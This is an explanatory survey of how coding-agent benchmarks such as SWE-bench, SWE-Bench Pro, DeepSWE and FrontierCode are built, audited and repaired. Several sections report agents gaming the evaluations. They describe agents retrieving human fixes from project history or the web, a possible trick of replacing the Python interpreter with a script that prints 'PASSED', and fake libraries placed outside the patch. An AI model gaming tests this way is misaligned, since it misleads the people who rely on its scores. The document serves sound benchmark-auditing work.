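If the same share of all 260 patches is wrong, about 74 are wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the project's full test suite, though PatchDiff found no difference. The total is about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of those that SWE-bench had accepted, and they raised the average score by 6.4 points. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and some of the undecided patches may also be wrong. The rate may differ for newer agents.

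One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy. In a mode where SymPy leaves expressions unevaluated, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 failed with an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The human programmer corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while CodeStory's patch switched the check off in that mode. Ordinary points then worked and the hidden tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. Like the patch that turned blank birthdays into today's date, this one stopped the error by letting bad data through.

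Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test in the project, so running the full suite would catch only some of the errors. Adding tests like PatchDiff's would catch more, but Brand and Denain warn that a test which only the reference patch can pass may make a task impossible. This is hard to avoid in cases like the 51 undecided patches, where the issue left a question open. A stricter test would have to settle that question, and an agent that had chosen a different reasonable answer would fail. Stricter tests can therefore reject more reasonable patches as well as more wrong ones, unless someone also rewrites the issue.

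Weak tests also affect comparisons between agents. Learn-by-interact originally scored 7.2 points higher than OpenHands, but the gap shrank to 2.2 points when Wang and colleagues excluded every patch that behaved differently from the reference. That exclusion is too strict, since some of those patches were correct, but the smaller gap suggests that part of the lead came from patches that may have been wrong. A patch that behaves correctly may still fall short of a project's standards, as maintainers found when they reviewed passing patches for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

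### Scaffolds and computing resources

The choice of scaffold can change a score by far more than the ten points seen with GPT-4o. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The lowest score came from an early scaffold that retrieved files for the model to read.

To compare models more fairly, the maintainers of SWE-bench also run them all with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. They warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold may not be comparable. The testing company Vals AI also uses mini-SWE-agent, and its results show that a more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. On its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a different product from the 2021 model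 of the same name).

Another difference is what the agent can look up. A copy of a project's repository may include later history that contains the human fix, and an agent with internet access can search for the fix online. The research organisation Epoch AI removes the later history and blocks network access in its runs of *SWE-bench Verified*. When the company Cursor applied such restrictions to a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell by 9.1 points and that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than 1 point. Much of the newer model's apparent lead without the restrictions could therefore have come from finding existing fixes.

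The computer that runs the agent also affects its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different settings for computing resources. The scaffold and tasks stayed the same. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory.

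Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was small enough to be due to chance. Many of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model solved tasks it couldn't solve before, because it could install large packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory. Tight limits favour agents that write economical code and generous limits favour agents that make good use of heavy tools, so scores obtained under different limits aren't directly comparable.

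SWE-bench tasks need less memory, so the effect was smaller. Anthropic gave the model up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on this type of benchmark unless the setups are documented and matched. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

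Scores also vary randomly. Anthropic notes that simple confidence intervals for them already span 1 to 2 points, even before differences in infrastructure are considered. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, one point is five tasks. A small gap between two companies' published scores is therefore weak evidence that one model is better at repairing software, especially if the companies used different scaffolds.

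### Scores in 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) analysed the 133 results on the public leaderboard up to September 2025, most of them from companies. The median score was 46.6% and the highest was 76.8%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because the scores are so close to the maximum.

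The gap between first and third place is four tasks. Anthropic reports a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five trials, in the model's *System Card* (2026). The two measurements of Claude Opus 5 differ by more than the scores of the top three models do.

The largest gains were on the longer tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks in each group that four models solved in Vals AI's tests, all using mini-SWE-agent. The times are the human reviewers' estimates from 2024.

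| Estimated time | Number of tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 73 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 48 | 75 | 88 | 97 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 14 | 43 | 74 | 90 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| All tasks | 500 | 54.4 | 78.2 | 88.6 | 97.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the short tasks but fewer than half of those in the one-to-four-hour group. Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of that group. The last group is too small to support any conclusion.

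With scores this high, the models have probably passed many of the tasks that OpenAI's audit found to be flawed. At 97.0%, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged flawed, the model must have passed the other 67. Some of those tasks may have been less unfair than the engineers thought. A capable model might guess a function name from a project's conventions, or fix related faults that the issue doesn't mention. It might also remember the original fix. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

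Anthropic checked for memorised answers when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Two online summaries of the model's *System Card* (April 2026), *SWE-bench* and *Section 6*, describe the check. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorised, based on signs such as copied code and distinctive comments, and allowed for similarities that any competent solution would have. The new model's gains remained at every threshold Anthropic used to filter out suspicious patches. This is good evidence that copying whole fixes doesn't explain the improvement. The check is less suited to a case like `edit_only`, where a model may have memorised a single name and written the rest of the patch itself.

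## A harder repair benchmark: SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 but retracted the recommendation that July after auditing the tasks.

### What Scale AI changed

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, mostly written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. It leaves out trivial changes of up to about ten lines. The average reference patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so none can dominate the score as Django does in SWE-bench Verified.

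Scale AI published 731 of the tasks, from 11 open-source projects. It withholds another 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source projects, so that it can later check whether models have adapted too closely to the published ones. The remaining 276 come from 18 private codebases it bought from startups, and it releases only scores for these.

This split is partly a defence against contamination. The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to keep the code out of companies' training data. But the code is still public, and a company may decide it can lawfully train on it. Private code is a stronger defence, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. The best early score on the startups' code was only 17.8%, though this could be because the code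 was harder as well as because models hadn't seen it.

Scale AI also tried to prevent failures like the one with `get_annotation`, a function name that the agent had no way to know. Each task has a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests call particular functions, the names of those functions. In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Under the requirements, the agent must write a function called `stage_from_google_books`, and the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one match.

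GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Some of the extra failures were probably valid solutions that the tests didn't anticipate. The requirements make grading fairer, but they leave the agent fewer decisions to make. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect how well a model follows detailed instructions rather than how well it resolves ambiguity.

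### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI notes that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months, but the two scores come from very different setups. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort, it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% without the $2 limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% without the $2 limit, so the best models of autumn 2025 could already score well above 23.3%.

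Claude Fable 5 scored the 80.3% in Anthropic's own scaffold, according to Wombatech, a site that compares published scores. The top score on Scale AI's standardised leaderboard in June 2026 was 59.1%, by GPT-5.4. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than with a plain command line. The models improved, but part of the 57-point rise comes from larger budgets and different scaffolds.

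### OpenAI's second audit

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored each project, ran its tests and studied why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

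The flaws fell into four categories:

- Overly strict tests, which the February audit called narrow tests, lower scores by demanding unstated implementation details.
- Underspecified prompts, which that audit called wide tests, lower scores by omitting behaviour that the tests check.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two. An agent that follows such instructions fails, so these lower scores too.
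- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change. They raise scores by passing incomplete solutions.

The reviewers disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on failed attempts and tasks with lenient tests produce few failures.

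An independent auditor had checked 100 randomly chosen tasks in February, with Claude's help, and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The audit also found a task whose tests required a wrong answer. A bug in Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix, so an agent that implemented the rule correctly would fail.

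Datacurve, a startup, ran its own check on 30 random tasks. It had ten model configurations attempt each task three times and used a language model to judge the results. VentureBeat reports that, by this measure, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve has an interest in the result because it sells coding data to AI companies, as Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* notes, and it published the figures to launch a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. The judge could also be wrong, and 30 tasks is a small sample. But OpenAI's audit also found that more of the flaws lower scores than raise them.

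### Is there a 70% ceiling?

An agent can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because it can still pass some of the broken ones. Claude Fable 5 must have done so to score 80.3%. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) attributes a "~70% noise ceiling" to OpenAI, but the phrase doesn't appear in OpenAI's article.

Claude Fable 5's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's engineers judged 249 tasks broken, so even if the model passed all 482 others, it must also have passed about 105 broken ones. The engineers chose low-coverage tests as the main flaw in 69 tasks, so low coverage could explain at most 69 of those passes. At least 36 more must have been on tasks with a different main flaw. The agent review's lower counts lead to the same conclusion, since the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks and low coverage could explain only 30 of them.

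By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the original benchmark, 93.0%, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*. To score that high, it must have passed at least 198 of the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken. As on SWE-bench Verified, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or it may have looked up the fix. The 30% is better understood as the share of tasks on which a pass or a failure is poor evidence of ability.

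### Answers in the project history

SWE-Bench Pro originally gave agents each project's full history, including the human fix, so the fix was often easy to look up. An agent could list every revision with `git log --all`, display the one with the fix and copy it.

Datacurve reviewed about 90 runs per model and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the answer in more than 12% of them. These lookups accounted for roughly 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models did so in around 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Differences between Claude and GPT scores on this benchmark therefore partly reflected how often the models looked up the answer.

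Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a fix from the project history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions. According to Hyrax, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor blocked access to both sources.

If 63% of the passes involved a retrieved fix, those passes contributed about 55 points of the original score. The model's score dropped by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without help. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result. A leading model copied the fix word for word from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked GitHub. An agent that looks up a fix may also be able to work it out, but its original score doesn't show whether it can.

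The testing company Artificial Analysis replaced the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE in June 2026, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder reports that the switch raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, above Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, which grades whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change.

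### Repairing the benchmark

Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the public tasks, in October 2026. Dan and colleagues required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and the hidden tests check, but not how to implement it.

A task from Vuls, a security scanner, shows the first half of the rule. The agent has to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents' code reported the folder name, `Sample.app`, as the instructions seemed to require, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instructions now state that the program should remove the `.app` ending.

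The second half of the rule applied to a task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service. The original instructions specified which function to edit and which block of code within it, which gave away much of the solution. The new version describes only which error the application should report when decryption fails.

Scale AI's own audits, which combined AI agents with human review, flagged 200 tasks for engineers to examine. (OpenAI's agent review also flagged 200, but the two lists are separate.) Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours on them, about two hours per task. After all the reviews, 68 of the 200 had been edited, 43 were unchanged and 89 had been discarded. The engineers didn't rewrite tests to fit the instructions, so they usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault. In one discarded Flipt task, a data cache that never returned anything could pass the tests.

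To check each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions. The edit went into V2 only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that the instructions are sufficient, though it doesn't show whether the tests would catch a wrong solution.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), counting earlier and later rounds of work. This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the 391 repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the tests and read the results, and some of those changes only stopped the grader from running unrelated tests.

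V2 also removes the later project history and blocks all network access except to the model. Its grader applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project instead of running the tests where the agent worked. Previously, an agent could have passed without editing the project by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED". Some agents that couldn't download a software library had made a fake one outside their patch, and grading on a fresh copy exposed this.

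Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, failing only four, and Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, solves 87.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% of V2, while the newer Fable 5.2 scored 93.0% on the original. Blocking retrieval should have lowered scores, so the repairs and removals must have raised them by more. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system had failed 18 on the original benchmark, and all the leading systems now solve 15. Many of the failures that remained on the original were therefore due to flaws in the benchmark.

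To separate the systems further, Dan and colleagues selected 51 hard tasks, each of which at least two of five model families had failed. This selection partly explains the wide spread in scores, from 52.9% to 98.0%. Models tested on V2 could also remember fixes, since the public fixes are older than the models.

### Tasks written for the benchmark

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro both build their tasks from code changes that programmers had already made. OpenAI concluded from its audit that this material is hard to convert into a fair test, because people wrote the issues and tests to collaborate with each other, often over a long discussion. It didn't recommend a replacement and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation.

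DeepSWE, which Datacurve released in May 2026, takes this approach. It has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there was no existing fix to memorise or retrieve. The developers also wrote tests that check what the program does, rather than how a particular programmer implemented it. One task asks the agent to extend a small programming language so that users can take, for example, every third item of a list.

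On average, the instructions are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, but the reference solutions add 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, by Datacurve's count. Early scores were also much further apart than on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, solved none.

The wording of the instructions also affected how agents worked. The instructions in SWE-Bench Pro included a rule against modifying any tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in only 28% and 18% of their runs, respectively. On DeepSWE, which had no such rule, both did so in over 80% of runs. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has since dropped the rule, and its grader undoes changes to the test files instead.

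Writing new tasks doesn't guarantee that they work. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) ran each reference solution against its task's tests soon after the release, and four of the 113 failed. Kim couldn't tell whether the cause was a faulty task, an unreliable test or a change in the project's dependencies. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve removed unreliable tests and fixed some outdated dependencies in June, and most scores moved by only a few points.

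DeepSWE's protection from contamination may not last, because Datacurve published the tasks with their solutions and future models could train on them. The set is also small, so each task is worth almost a percentage point, and few of the tasks involve finding a bug. A mined task starts from a change that a project wanted and accepted, but nobody submitted DeepSWE's reference solutions to the projects, so their maintainers have never decided whether to merge them.

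## Whether a maintainer would merge it: METR's study and FrontierCode

A maintainer may reject a patch that fixes an issue and breaks nothing, because someone has to maintain the code afterwards. In a study for METR published in March 2026, Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush asked maintainers to review agents' patches that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. Roughly half weren't good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for how strict the same maintainers were with human-written patches.

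### How METR ran the reviews

Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on 95 issues, about a fifth of the benchmark. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. METR took the patches from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR put each patch into a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. Since the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Projects normally require patches to include tests, but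 METR told the maintainers to overlook missing ones because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

In the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This assumes the tests never fail a patch a maintainer would accept, which is doubtful given OpenAI's finding that many of the tests are too strict. METR checked the assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one issue. The 31 patches weren't a random sample, but correcting for that error rate hardly changed the results.

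### The human patches that maintainers turned down

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the benchmark's reference patches, all written by people and already merged by the projects. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

Most of the rejected reference patches were close to mergeable. On average, maintainers rated the reference patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR concludes that the decision to accept a nearly mergeable patch is partly subjective. A project's standards may also have changed since the original merge, or the first reviewer may have accepted a compromise that made sense only after a long discussion. The study can't separate these explanations because only one maintainer reviewed each patch.

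METR used the 68% to adjust the models' scores. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. A model whose patches were as acceptable as the human ones would score 100%.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so a raw score of 34% could mean an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject mergeable patches but never accept unmergeable ones. If they accepted 68% of mergeable patches and 10% of unmergeable ones, a raw score of 34% would mean that about 41% of the model's patches were mergeable, not 50%. On the other hand, maintainers might recognise human patches that are already in the project and accept them more readily, which would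 make the baseline too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

One maintainer's verdict is therefore weak evidence about a single patch, although averages over many patches can still show a difference between groups. A benchmark that scored AI reviewers on agreement with one maintainer would also mark them down for some objections that another maintainer would have shared.

### How large the gap was

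After the adjustment, the share of tasks on which a model's patch passed the tests was, on average, 24.2 percentage points higher than the share on which maintainers would merge it. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

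The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. With only one or two maintainers per project, pytest's larger gap could reflect either higher project standards or a stricter reviewer. In a second analysis, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half of what the tests suggested, so minor objections don't explain the result.

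The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't resolve the issue correctly, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Part of the gap therefore comes from the weak tests that Wang and colleagues investigated rather than from the maintainers' taste.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

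METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

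### What METR does not claim

METR argues against reading a score of 60% as the ability to resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided, but it doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would usually revise the patch and resubmit it. METR therefore doesn't claim that these models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It also doesn't present the study as a fair comparison between people and AI.

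The models METR tested are also old. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Current models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, so applying the "roughly half" figure to them would require a new study.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), a Microsoft study, examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human programmer. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation, which a maintainer may well want, so the additional lines are not necessarily the verbosity that maintainers complain about.

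Goel and colleagues tested whether the agents' code was necessary by removing one block of each patch at a time and rerunning the hidden tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for the human patches. But the hidden tests miss some behaviour that matters. When the researchers added a stricter check that tried more inputs and compared the results with those of the human fix, the human patches scored 4.5 points higher than the agents' patches.

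Of the agents' unneeded code blocks that the researchers probed, 89% changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error on an input that the tests didn't cover. A reviewer has good reason to question these changes, because nobody asked for them and no test checks them.

### FrontierCode's rubrics

Recruiting maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

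Every task has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which cover anything that would make the maintainer refuse to merge the patch. The rest cover qualities, such as readability, that wouldn't necessarily prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the total weight of the criteria it meets.

A rubric for the `parse_date` fix might give 40% for importing blank birthdays correctly, 30% for handling ordinary dates as before, 20% for following the project's naming conventions and 10% for readable tests. If the first two are blockers, a patch that fails only the naming conventions scores 80%, but a patch that breaks ordinary dates scores zero even if it meets the other three criteria.

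Cognition reports the average score over five runs, at the reasoning effort that suits the model best. It separately calculates the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. This pass rate is the share of attempts that clear every blocker, and it is always at least as high as the score because a passing patch can't earn more than 100%.

The criteria use several kinds of grader. Hidden tests check behaviour, and other checks limit which files the patch may change or how many lines it may add. To check the agent's own tests, the grader runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model scores the diff's style and design against the maintainer's written instructions. Part of a FrontierCode score therefore depends on AI code review, and Cognition's announcement gives no separate error rate for that review.

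One task comes from `jsonschema`, a tool written in C++. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so these patches scored zero.

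In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Version 1.1 added a rule against looking up answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may use the internet, but a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

### Version 2.0 and its scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and includes security patches and performance improvements. Its tasks have 43% more blockers, and the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines.

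Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correct behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention but an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a faster version of part of a graph library. That prompt lists the cases the hidden tests cover, states the required speed-up and even mentions that Python treats `1` and `True` as equal.

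The harder tasks lowered every model's score and spread the models out.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
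| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison table. That is 3.6 points above Cognition's figure for Claude Opus 5.5, a small enough lead that a difference in scaffold or settings could matter.

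FrontierCode's standard can be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found subtle mistakes in the merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A patch that scores zero may therefore be no worse than code already in the project.

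### Cognition's interest in the result

Cognition selects the tasks, approves the rubrics and runs the leaderboard, and it also trains coding models, including SWE-2 in the table. SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, which is evidence against crude favouritism towards Cognition's own models. But the company still decides which qualities the benchmark rewards, and because it sells software built around language models, it benefits if people believe the models alone are far from good enough.

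Outsiders can't check those decisions, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI copies its FrontierCode scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't independent confirmation. Epoch AI also notes that models run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, which makes their scores harder to compare.

Cognition's main claim about accuracy is hard to interpret because its announcement gives two versions. Cognition says in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. These are different measurements, since false positives are wrong solutions that pass, while misclassification errors also include correct solutions that fail.

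The quality control was extensive. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the rubric would reject it. Devin looked for further loopholes. Lu and colleagues conclude that maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies the criteria, but they don't report asking maintainers to review passing patches and decide whether to merge them, as METR did. This is a significant omission because METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the patches their own projects had merged.

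The same two models lead on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar design. Pigott collected 100 tasks from engineers. The grading treats faults that would prevent a merge as blockers and gives partial credit for everything else. Most of the criteria run code, and nearly half of the tasks come with lazy, adversarial or alternative solutions that the grader has to classify correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46.5%. Pigott has published 24 of the tasks with their graders for other researchers to inspect.

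### Whether unstated requirements are fair

OpenAI criticised SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for testing behaviour that the task descriptions didn't mention, whereas FrontierCode tests such behaviour on purpose. The two positions are partly compatible, because OpenAI objected to requirements that are "not reasonably inferable" and accepted that an agent can often resolve an ambiguity by studying nearby code and the project's conventions.

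By that standard, the pylint task that depended on the name `get_annotation` was unfair. Requiring the agent to fix the same bug in a parallel part of the program is fair, since the agent can find the second copy by searching. FrontierCode also avoids the pylint problem by using a language model to adapt the tests when an agent chooses a different function name or error message, but a faulty adaptation could let a wrong patch through.

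The `LOG_WARNING()` blocker is harder to judge. The prompt told the agent to use the function for every warning message, and a three-line warning is arguably one message. An experienced C++ programmer would probably see why splitting it is a bad idea, but another might not. In a real review, the maintainer would point out the problem and the programmer would fix it in a few minutes. Here the patch scores zero, the same as one that doesn't compile.

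One way to test whether a requirement can be inferred is to give the task to engineers who haven't seen the answer, as Scale AI did with the edited tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the version 1.0 tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair, but the announcement doesn't say how often they passed. A low score could therefore mean either that agents lack judgement or that the rubric contains preferences nobody could guess.

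### SWE-Gate: testing the constraint separately

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rubric with a second set of hidden tests. Functional tests check whether the patch fixes the bug, and constraint tests check one further requirement of the kind reviewers raise.

The requirements come from real reviews. In one, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, added a way to leave certain fields out of the output. It worked but changed the format of a public data structure, and a reviewer warned that this would break other people's programs. The reviewer suggested an optional parameter instead, and the contributor agreed. One test can check that the fields disappear from the output, and another can check that code written for the old format still runs.

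To build a task, a language model extracts a requirement like this from a review and looks for a different project where the requirement would make sense. It then plants a bug there and writes both kinds of test, along with two sample fixes. One fix passes the functional tests but breaks the constraint, which shows that the functional tests don't already cover the constraint. The other passes everything, which shows that an agent can satisfy both. People inspected every task that passed the automated checks, leaving 303 tasks in 75 Python projects.

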